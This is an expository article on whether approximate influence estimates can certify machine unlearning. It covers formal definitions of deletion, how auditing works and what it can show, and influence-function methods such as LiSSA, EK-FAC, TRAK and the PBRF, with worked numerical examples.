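# Can approximate influence estimates certify that training data no longer shapes a model?

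## What a deletion claim says and what could support it

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of chosen training records from a trained model. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require a company, with some exceptions, to erase their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still open to debate. The same problem arises when people withdraw consent. UK Biobank holds the genetic and medical records of half a million people, and researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on them. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an e-mail in which the Biobank told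 researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used.

A model of this kind is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, which is the average error of the model's predictions over all the records. Each step uses a small batch of records and starts from the weights the previous step produced. By the end, one patient's record has slightly shifted a great many weights that other patients' records have also shifted, and no group of weights belongs to that patient alone. Erasing the patient's row from the database prevents further use of the row but leaves the weights unchanged. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that someone who can only query the model can often still recover information about the row. One way is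 membership inference, guessing from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data.

The forget set is the records whose effect must be removed, and the retain set is the records that stay. The sure way to remove that effect is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. Because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random, retraining can produce a range of models, and this range is the retraining reference. Unlearning aims to get close to the reference with less computation than retraining. A company that says it has succeeded may mean any of at least three things.

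### Three claims that pass for one

A deletion claim may mean that the model is distributed as if it had been trained without the forget set (the retraining claim). It may mean that nobody can tell from the model's outputs that the forget set was in the training data (the detection claim). Or it may mean that the model no longer has some piece of knowledge (the knowledge claim).

Suppose a language model learned from a web page that gives a woman's phone number, and she asks for the page's removal. If the company retrains from scratch without the page, the retraining claim is true. But if an old conference programme in the retain set lists the same number, the new model may still produce it, which would make the knowledge claim false. If the company instead replaces the weights with random ones, the number is gone and no test can distinguish the page from pages the model never saw. The knowledge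 and detection claims are then true, but the retraining claim is false because a retrained model would write fluent English, not noise. A third option is to edit the model until no prompt yields the number and change nothing else. The knowledge claim is then true for the number, but the model still predicts the page's other sentences with unusually high confidence, so an observer can infer that it was trained on the page, and the detection claim is false.

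Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) that a model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments explained many of these cases, and others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When the filter also caught partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. So a model may still complete a passage after a company has deleted it, which makes a successful completion weak evidence that the deletion failed to happen. A problem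 like the random-weights case also arises in testing. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, observe that a classifier giving random answers passes a leading membership-inference test for unlearning, because it treats deleted and never-seen records alike.

A model can also stop answering questions about deleted data while that data still shapes it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, consider a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. Further training could make it refuse every question in that collection while it kept the general skill it had gained from the solutions. The retraining claim requires removing that skill too, to the extent that a model retrained without the solutions would lack it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found something similar in image classifiers. They applied several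 unlearning methods, then tried to restore the removed knowledge with small changes to the weights. In this test, every method except fine-tuning on the retain set gave results clearly different from those of a retrained model.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for the retraining claim and call the other two claims suppression, editing or alignment. This narrower usage has a practical advantage because only the retraining claim has a standard mathematical definition.

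### Exact and approximate unlearning

D is the training data, F is the forget set and D∖F is the retain set. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is a trained model, and U is the unlearning algorithm, which takes that model and F and returns a new model. Both algorithms may involve chance. Unlearning is exact if U(A(D), F) and A(D∖F) have the same probability distribution. Ginart and colleagues gave this definition for the deletion of a single record. The unlearned and retrained models need not have the same weights, since even two retraining runs would produce different ones.

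Exactness is rarely affordable for a large network, so most work relaxes it. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] + δ.

The definition takes its form from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output may depend on one person's data. Let S be the set of all models that produce the woman's phone number, and suppose that 2% of retraining runs would yield a model in S. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, at most 5.4% of unlearning runs may do so. The second inequality rules out the random-weights trick, because nearly all retrained models write fluent English and no model with random weights does, so no reasonable ε can satisfy it. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

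δ deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it can allow an occasional total failure. A procedure that retrains without the deleted data 99 times out of 100, and otherwise returns the old model unchanged, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. So δ has to be very small before ε means much.

Definitions also differ in scope. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) requires the inequalities to hold for every dataset and every record in it. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) fix one dataset and one forget set in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, and they acknowledge that this definition is weaker. Under it, an ε that holds for one batch of deletions is no evidence about later batches.

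Requiring the unlearned weights to lie close to the retrained ones is not enough, because even a small difference can reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a toy linear model in which each training record switches on its own private feature. Training with weight decay, which pulls unused weights to zero, gives a feature a non-zero weight only if its record was in the data. If an unlearning step shrinks that weight from 2 to 0.001, the model is very near the retrained one, where the weight is exactly zero, but anyone who reads the 0.001 knows that the record was there. The set of models with a non-zero weight at that position has probability one under unlearning and zero under retraining, so no finite ε can satisfy the definition, however small the distance between the weights.

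### How much an observer can learn at a given ε

Picture an observer who holds the released model and weighs two histories. In one, the model learned from the record and the company then unlearned it. In the other, the company trained the model without the record. Bayes' rule multiplies the observer's prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities of this model under the two histories, and with δ = 0 that ratio is at most e^ε. From even odds, then, confidence in the first history can reach at most

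e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 1 / (1 + e^−ε),

which is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, give the same formula for differential privacy, and *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) extends it to an observer who starts from some other suspicion.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest confidence from 50% | Highest confidence from 10% |
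|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The last column is more worrying because at ε = 5 an observer who began with a mild hunch may end up nearly certain. The privacy blogger Ted uses this example as a warning in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*. The same limits apply to error rates. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, a test that wrongly accuses 1% of honestly retrained models can catch at most 2.7% of unlearned ones, but with ε = 5 it can catch up to 99.3%.

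These figures are upper bounds, and actual observers usually do worse. Lowy and colleagues call the theoretical guarantee at ε of 7 or more essentially vacuous, but they also report that models trained with such values resist the best known membership attacks. They attribute this partly to attackers not knowing the other records in the data. This resistance may reassure an engineer, but it is less useful to someone who has to rely on the guarantee, which provides only the upper bound.

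### Why retraining is the reference

One argument for using retraining as the reference is that the forget set and the training procedure determine the result, so nobody has to decide which facts or skills the model should lose. Another is that when someone withdraws consent, retraining shows what the model would have been if they had never taken part.

Critics object to using retraining as the baseline partly because of its cost, since nobody retrains a frontier model for each request. Yoon and colleagues reply that retraining is still the right standard, and that a company that cannot afford it should name a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before the forget set was added to its training data. Bogen and colleagues object that somebody has to decide what belongs in the forget set, and a request such as "remove Spiderman" has no natural boundary.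 It is unclear, for example, whether photographs of children in Halloween costumes count. This objection seems fair for requests that name a concept, but it has much less force when a request names particular rows in a table.

The hardest objection is that no inspection of a model's weights can prove deletion. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show that different batches of records can produce almost identical training steps. A dishonest company could therefore take the log of its original training run, replace every batch that contains the deleted record with another that has nearly the same effect, and present the unchanged model as one that never saw the record. Thudi and colleagues carried out such forgeries on standard models and datasets, and concluded that unlearning is a property of the procedure. The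 formulas above are partly consistent with this conclusion, since they compare the distributions that two procedures generate, but an outsider who receives one model never sees a distribution. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) adds that a company free to choose fresh randomness at each check could pass a comparison with retraining without deleting anything.

Proving a deletion claim therefore requires showing both that the procedure has the required property and that the company ran it. For the second part, *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes a cryptographic proof that the server executed the unlearning algorithm correctly and that the record is absent from the new training set. This would expose a company that skipped the work, but a company could still pass the check with an algorithm that removes too little of the record's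 influence.

### Predictions, certificates and audits

Evidence about the deletion procedure varies widely in strength. A prediction is an estimate of what retraining would have produced, with no stated limit on its error. A certificate is a proved upper bound on the remaining influence, typically given as ε and δ, and it holds only under its assumptions. An audit is an experiment that looks for remaining influence and gives a lower bound on ε.

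Suppose a company claims ε = 1 with δ = 0. An auditor builds a test that starts from even odds and identifies the right history 90% of the time. That accuracy requires an ε of at least 2.2, so the claim is false, statistical error aside. If the auditor's best test is right 55% of the time, the lower bound on ε is only 0.2. That result is consistent with the company's claim, but also with a claim of ε = 20, because a better test might exist. Triantafillou and colleagues say of their competition that a poor attacker's failure reveals little about the quality of unlearning, so they run many attacks on each record and keep the strongest. Sarmasarkar and colleagues accordingly describe their auditor as a tool for falsifying claims.

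Certificates give the upper bound on ε that a deletion claim needs, but they are hard to obtain. Most known certificates assume that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of deep networks.

An influence estimate predicts, from the trained model and without retraining, how the model would change if some training records counted for slightly less in the loss. Much of its appeal is that it can take far less compute than retraining, and it gives a figure for each record. A figure close to zero after unlearning is a prediction and does not by itself prove that the records no longer affect the model. Guo and colleagues did build a certificate on an influence calculation for linear models, but they first had to prove a bound on the calculation's error and add random noise during training to hide what the error might reveal about the deleted records.

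## Computing an influence estimate for deleted records

An influence estimate extrapolates the effect of fully deleting a record from the rate at which the trained weights change as that record begins to count for less.

Statisticians developed the method for much smaller models. Frank Hampel introduced the influence curve in 1974 to measure how much a single observation can change a statistical estimate. Around 1980, Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg used the idea to find the records that most affect a regression. One of their datasets had 24 records and 10 features. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

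### From a small reweighting to a deletion

Write θ for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on a record z, and R(θ) for the training loss, which is the average of L over all n records. Now add a small multiple ε of one record's loss, and let θ(ε) be the weights that minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The trained model is θ(0). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the record's share of the average, so θ(−1/n) is the model trained without it. This notation assumes that the loss has a single minimum. If there were several, θ(ε) could mean any of them, and two training runs could end at different minima whether or not the record was included.

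At a minimum the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss in each weight, is zero. For every ε, therefore,

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 this reduces to ∇R(θ(0)) = 0, which is true only if training ran to convergence, the point where no small change to the weights could lower the loss. Engineers usually stop training large networks earlier. Koh and Liang show that the leftover gradient then adds a term that is the same for every record. This term represents how further training would have changed the weights, and the influence estimate omits it.

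The next step needs the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ(0). It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. By the implicit function theorem, if H is invertible then the equation above defines a smooth path θ(ε) near ε = 0. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, H has no inverse, because the weights could slide that way at no cost and nothing in the equation fixes where they stop. With an invertible H, differentiating the equation and setting ε = 0 gives

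H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(0)) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0)).

This is the influence function. A record that the model fits badly tends to have a large gradient and hence a large influence. The factor H⁻¹ accounts for what Koh and Liang call the resistance of the other records. A gradient in a direction where their losses barely change moves the weights a long way.

To predict a deletion, multiply this rate by −1/n:

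θ(−1/n) − θ(0) ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0)).

The rate is exact only at ε = 0, but the formula treats it as constant from there to ε = −1/n. For a whole forget set, one first sums the records' gradients, because the first-order estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates.

Adding the resulting vector to the trained weights would be an attempt at unlearning. Often, though, people only want to predict the effect on some output and leave the model alone. By the chain rule, the loss on a test input t changes by about

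(1/n) ∇L(t, θ(0))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0)).

A positive value means that deleting the record should make the model worse on t.

### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ with loss ½(θ − z)². The best fit is the mean, 4. At that point the gradient for the record 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian H is 1. The predicted change in θ from deleting 10 is −6/4 = −1.5, so the estimate is 2.5. Retraining without 10 gives the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

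The loss here has one minimum, H is invertible and the fit is exact, so the whole error comes from treating a deletion as a small change. The exact path is

θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε).

The slope of the mean is 6 at ε = 0 but 10.7 at ε = −1/4. As the 10 counts for less, the other three numbers make up more of the total weight, so each further reduction of the same size moves the mean more than the last.

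A Newton step avoids this error. Newton's method fits a parabola to the loss at the current point and moves to the parabola's lowest point by subtracting the gradient divided by the curvature. For the summed loss of the retain set at θ = 4, the gradient is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and the curvature is 3, so the step is −6/3 = −2 and lands on 2. The first-order estimate uses the same gradient but divides it by 4, since its curvature still includes the deleted record. The Newton step is exact here because squared loss is a parabola. With other losses, the curvature changes as θ changes, so the Newton step is also an approximation.

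One can also correct the first-order estimate directly. A record's leverage, h, is roughly the share of the curvature that the record itself supplies, here 1/4. Dividing the predicted change by 1 − h turns −1.5 into −2. In ordinary linear regression the leverages add up to the number of weights, so with 100 weights and a million records the correction is negligible. With 500 weights and 1,000 records the average leverage is 1/2, and a typical first-order estimate captures only half of the true change. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, find the same underestimation in logistic regression when the weights rival the records in number. They propose correcting each record's estimate separately and adding up the results. This is cheap, but it can miss badly when several records go at once:

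| Deleted | First-order estimate | Sum of corrected estimates | Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 10 | 2.75 | 2.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Deleting two records removes both of their contributions to the curvature, and corrections made one record at a time do not account for that.

How much the choice between the two estimates matters in general depends on the number of deleted records, k, and the number of weights, d. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyzes this for logistic regression on random Gaussian inputs, with n much larger than k² and d². For a random forget set, the error of the Newton step grows like kd/n², and the gap between the two estimates grows like √(kd)(k + d)/n². For one deletion from a model with 100 weights, the gap is therefore about ten times the Newton error,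 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. People still prefer the first-order estimate for large jobs because it can use the same inverse Hessian for every forget set, whereas the Newton step needs a new one each time.

The chain rule adds another error. Suppose the test input is the number 3. Its loss at θ = 4 is ½ and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts a change of −1.5 and a new loss of −1, which is impossible for a squared loss. After retraining, the loss is still ½, because the retrained weight, 2, is as far from 3 as 4 is. Evaluating the loss at the estimated weight, 2.5, gives 0.125, which is possible but still wrong.

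### Solving for the change without inverting the Hessian

A network with p weights has a Hessian H with p² entries. For a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ entries, or about four million terabytes at four bytes each. The estimate needs only H⁻¹v for a particular vector v, not H⁻¹ itself. This product is the solution x of Hx = v, and software can multiply H by a vector without storing H, using roughly as much computation as a gradient requires.

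Most users of influence functions start with a puzzling output and search for the training records behind it. They take v to be the gradient of that output, solve once, and compare the solution with the gradient of every training record. For a large language model, this comparison can take as much computation as the original training, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Checking a deletion is easier because the records are already known. The checker can take v to be the sum of the forget set's gradients, solve once, and use the solution to predict the change on any number of test inputs. The main reason for avoiding the Newton step also weakens, since with a single forget set an iterative solver can use the retain set's Hessian without extra computation.

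Koh and Liang describe two such solvers. One, conjugate gradient, minimises ½xᵀHx − vᵀx, which is lowest where Hx = v. Each step improves x and requires a pass over all the training data. An exact answer can take p steps, but users stop much sooner.

LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) works from random samples of the data. It extends the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … from numbers to matrices:

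H⁻¹v = v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …,

where I is the identity matrix and the user has first scaled the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1. Each new term takes one multiplication by H, which LiSSA estimates from a single record or a small batch. On a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of digits, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps and got an accurate answer from fewer record evaluations than one pass over the data would take.

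Deep networks are harder because their curvature varies widely between directions. Ten terms of the series recover 99.9% of the answer in a direction where the scaled curvature is 0.5, but a thousand terms recover only 63% where it is 0.001. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that LiSSA can need thousands of steps and that stopping early shrinks these low-curvature components. They also find that good influence estimates depend on those components.

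### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

Both solvers assume that the curvature is positive in every direction. In a deep network, the curvature is zero or negative in some directions, and dividing by negative curvature reverses the sign of the predicted change. The usual remedy is to solve with the matrix G + λI instead. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) still uses this remedy for language models.

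G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the weights. For common losses, this guarantees that G has no negative curvature. The discarded part is each output's curvature in the weights, multiplied by the slope of the loss in that output, so it is zero when the model fits every record perfectly.

That explains a result in *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025). They trained small eight-layer networks on images of digits and compared the exact Hessian with a series of increasingly crude approximations. They measured accuracy by how well the estimates ranked the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. Switching from H to G caused 72% of the total loss of accuracy across the series after 10 passes over the data, but only 5% after 1,000 passes. The substitution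 is therefore most doubtful for models whose training stopped early, which include many large networks.

G can still have zero curvature in some directions, so damping adds a positive constant λ to its diagonal. The calculation then divides by the curvature plus λ. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a convolutional network. At that value, damping barely changes the predicted movement in a direction of curvature 1, halves it at curvature 0.01, and leaves only about 1% of it at curvature 0.0001.

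Damping changes what an influence estimate approximates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, show that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖² for moving away from the trained weights. Retraining has no such penalty, and they argue that a damped estimate instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In the four-number example, λ = 1 halves the predicted change, which moves the estimate from 2.5 to 3.25. A large enough λ makes the predicted effect of any deletion arbitrarily small, so an outsider learns little from an influence estimate without knowing the λ used.

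### EK-FAC

LiSSA and conjugate gradient repeat their whole computation for each new vector v. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) builds an easy-to-invert approximation of G once and reuses it for every v.

It first ignores all interactions between layers, leaving one block of G per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has 10¹² entries. But each weight's entry in the layer's gradient is the product of the input signal at one end of the weight and the loss gradient at the other. If the input signals were statistically independent of these loss gradients, the block would factor into two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one for the signals and one for the gradients, and inverting those two would invert the whole block.

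They are not really independent, and the eigenvalue correction fixes part of the resulting error. The two small matrices give a set of directions in weight space (the eigenvectors) and an estimate of the curvature along each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each estimate with the measured average squared size of the gradient along that direction. It computes these gradients using labels sampled from the model's own predictions. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured value.

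| Method | Approximate work for p weights and n records | Remaining solver error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | np² + p³ | None |
| Conjugate gradient | np per step, at most p steps | Shrinks with more steps |
| LiSSA | p per sampled record, often thousands of steps | Shrinks with more steps and repeats |
| EK-FAC | p^1.5 once per model, then little per vector | Fixed |
| EK-FAC followed by LiSSA-style steps | EK-FAC plus hundreds of steps | Shrinks with more steps |

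Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models of up to 52 billion weights. In their tests it was about as accurate as LiSSA and solved for H⁻¹v orders of magnitude faster. It needs extra memory, since for a square layer the stored matrices take three times as much space as the layer itself. Grosse and colleagues also treated the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different words, as fixed, so the estimate omits any influence that a deleted record has through those weights.

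More computation cannot reduce EK-FAC's error, because the error comes from its assumptions. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive a bound on this error that depends only on how well the measured curvatures match the true ones. However, their derivation assumes that G and its approximation have the same eigenvectors, and Hong and colleagues found that the true and approximate eigenvectors differ more as networks get deeper. Ignoring the interactions between layers also reduces accuracy more than its numerical error suggests. After 1,000 passes, that step contributed 8% of the numerical error in Hong and colleagues' chain of approximations but 47% of the lost accuracy.

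Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, combines EK-FAC and LiSSA. Its first step produces the EK-FAC estimate, and further steps like those of LiSSA then correct it. EK-FAC rescales each step so that the flat directions no longer converge more slowly than the rest. On a convolutional network, where EK-FAC does poorly, the correlation between predicted and actual retraining results rose from 0.25 to 0.6, though the higher figure also involved averaging over several trained models. For a single deletion, that improvement seems worth a few hundred extra steps.

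### TRAK

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel; Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reduces the size of the problem before solving it. It turns a neural network into a model close to logistic regression, for which Daryl Pregibon derived the leave-one-out Newton step in 1981.

The method first replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights. In this approximation a record's input features are the derivatives of the network's output on that record, one per weight. A billion features are too many to work with, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that compresses them to a much shorter list of k numbers, roughly preserving the angles and lengths between records. Let φᵢ be the compressed list for record i, Φ the matrix of all of them, and qᵢ the probability the model gives to the record's correct label. The score of record i for a test input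 t is

φ(t)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − qᵢ).

The matrix to invert is now only k by k. TRAK averages the scores over several independently trained models. It then shrinks them towards zero, setting the smallest to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few records matter for any one prediction. Park and colleagues report that TRAK matches datamodels, which are predictors fitted on many retrained models, with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time.

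Pregibon's formula also divides by one minus the record's leverage, the same correction that turned 2.5 into 2 above. Park and colleagues dropped this division, along with a weighting matrix, because neither made much difference to their results. But they judged the scores by rank correlation, which measures whether predictions come in the right order and ignores their size. That suits a search for the most influential records, but the size matters for a deletion claim because the claim depends on how much influence is left.

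In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) measure how each step changes the size of the estimate. Their theory covers models with fewer weights than training records. The Newton formula adds almost no error, but the linear approximation's error can be as large as the influence it estimates. The compression then shrinks a record's score for its own output to about k/d of its previous value, where d is the number of weights. This happens because the leverages add up to the number of features, so the average leverage falls when there are fewer features.

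Scores for unrelated inputs shrink more slowly, by about √(k/d), so heavy compression can make a real effect hard to distinguish from irrelevant ones. In a simulated classifier with 200 weights, Tong and colleagues compared a record's effect on the model's output for that same record with its effect on unrelated inputs. When they retrained the model, the 5th percentile of same-record effects was 1.66 times the 95th percentile of unrelated effects. After compression to 20 features, that ratio was 0.42. A small TRAK score for a deleted record may therefore reflect the compression or the final shrinking, even when retraining would show a clear change.

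## Why the estimate differs from retraining a deep network

An influence estimate describes how the model changes near its trained weights, whereas retraining starts over. If the training loss has a single minimum, both lead to the same model. The loss of a deep network has many minima, so an estimate can accurately predict the local effect of a deletion and still fail to predict the model that retraining would produce.

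### A loss with two basins

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its training loss on the full data is

(θ² − 1)²/4 − 0.1θ.

The first term has two equally low points, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them. The second tilts the curve down to the right. One record contributes −0.2θ to this loss, so deleting it reverses the tilt and leaves

(θ² − 1)²/4 + 0.1θ.

Training starts at θ = 0 and uses gradient descent, which moves downhill in small steps. It stops at about θ = 1.047 on the full data and at about θ = −1.047 without the record.

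The influence estimate uses the curvature of the full loss at the trained weight, 3θ² − 1 ≈ 2.29, and the gradient of the record's contribution, −0.2. The predicted change is −0.2/2.29 ≈ −0.087, which puts the weight at 0.959, on the wrong side of zero.

Cold-start retraining begins again from the original initial weights, while warm-start retraining continues from the trained ones. The estimate, 0.959, misses the warm-start answer by 0.013 and the cold-start answer by 2.0. The warm start begins at 1.047 and ends at 0.946, because gradient descent cannot climb the hump into the other basin (the region from which descent reaches a given minimum). A single Newton step also gives 0.959, because the record's contribution to the loss is linear and removing it leaves the curvature unchanged. Further Newton steps converge to 0.946.

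Even for a cold start, the influence function gives the correct slope at the record's full weight, but that slope doesn't predict the jump that comes later. As the record's weight gradually drops to half, the cold-start answer falls from 1.047 to 1, and then it jumps to −1.

Koh and Liang could not have seen such a jump in their check on a convolutional network because they used a warm start. They removed each of the 100 records with the largest estimated influence in turn, each time continuing training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps.

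Real networks can change basins after tiny disturbances. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, altered the copy slightly, and trained both networks on the same batches in the same order. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, where a rise means that the networks ended in different basins. Altering a single weight reliably caused this early in training, but not later.

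This probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of retraining. A cold start without a record departs from the original run at the first batch that would have contained that record, often during the first pass over the data, when training is most sensitive, whereas a warm start introduces the change at the end, when training is most stable. However, two networks can lie in different basins and still behave identically, for instance if they differ only in the order of their neurons, so judging a deletion requires comparing outputs.

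### From retraining to the estimate in five steps

Bae and colleagues made that comparison, partly in response to experiments that had led Basu and colleagues to call influence estimates fragile. Bae's team built a series of models from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate, changed one thing at each step, and measured how much the outputs changed. In the table, z denotes the deleted record, θ⁰ the original initial weights, and θˢ the weights at which training stopped.

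| Model | What training minimises | Start | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | R(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) | θ⁰ | |
| Warm-start retraining | The same | θˢ | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal retraining | The same, plus (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | As above, but with R(θ) replaced by a penalty for changing the model's predictions | θˢ | Non-convergence gap |
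| Linearised PBRF | ½(θ − θˢ)ᵀG(θ − θˢ) − (1/n) ∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀθ + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | Linearization error |
| Influence estimate | An approximate solution of the previous row, from LiSSA | θˢ | Solver error |

Setting the gradient of the linearised objective to zero gives θ − θˢ = (1/n)(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ), which is the damped influence estimate from the previous section. Solver error is the error LiSSA adds by solving this equation inexactly.

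Bae and colleagues call the first three differences gaps because they are differences between correct answers to different questions. The last two are errors because they come from approximating an answer.

The proximity gap comes from the damping penalty. In the two-basin example, setting λ = 1 makes the penalty strong enough to remove the left-hand basin. The penalised loss then has one minimum, at 0.982, which descent would reach from any starting point.

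The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose training in the example had stopped at θ = 0.9. Warm-start retraining without the record would then raise the weight to 0.946, while the influence formula applied at 0.9 predicts a fall of 0.14. The weight rises because retraining also completes the original training, which increases the weight by more than the deletion reduces it.

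Bae and colleagues regard that extra training as a nuisance and consider the influence estimate more informative here. The example supports them, since continuing from 0.9 leads to 1.047 with the record and 0.946 without it, so removing the record lowers the result. They also continued training four small networks with and without the record and took the difference. Influence estimates had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm-start retraining. However, the subtraction does not remove the warm-start gap, because both runs begin from weights already influenced by the record.

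### The proximal Bregman response function

The PBRF avoids the second training run by changing the objective so that the existing model is already optimal. Write f(θ, xᵢ) for the model's output on record i. The PBRF for deleting z is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far a new output y has moved from the old output yˢ. If ℓᵢ(y) is the loss on record i when the output is y, then

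Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

If the loss is plotted against the model's output, the divergence is the height of the curve at y above its tangent line at yˢ. It is zero when the output has not changed, and it is never negative for the usual losses because their curves bend upward. For squared loss ½(y − t)², where t is the correct answer, the divergence simplifies to ½(y − yˢ)², which depends on the model's earlier prediction but not on the correct answer. For classifiers, using the divergence has the same effect as training on the model's own earlier predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

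The divergence term thus keeps every prediction near its old value. The term −(1/n) L(z, θ) decreases as the loss on the deleted record rises, so minimizing it makes the model fit that record less closely. The last term is the damping penalty. Without a deletion, only the first and last terms remain. Both are zero at θˢ and never negative, so the existing model is a minimum even if its training never converged.

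The sum runs over all the training records, including z. If the model has memorised z and predicts it perfectly, the loss on z has zero slope at yˢ, so the divergence for z is its loss minus a constant. The term −(1/n) L(z, θ) cancels that loss, and the remaining terms are smallest at θˢ. The PBRF for deleting a perfectly memorised record is therefore the original model, whereas a model retrained without the record might predict it badly.

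### How large the differences are

In each setting, Bae and colleagues trained a model on all the data, then deleted one random record and trained the models in the chain. They repeated this for 20 records. They measured each gap or error as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data. The models ranged from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer (the type of network used for language models) trained on newspaper text.

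| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, images of digits | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, images of digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
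| Transformer, newspaper text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

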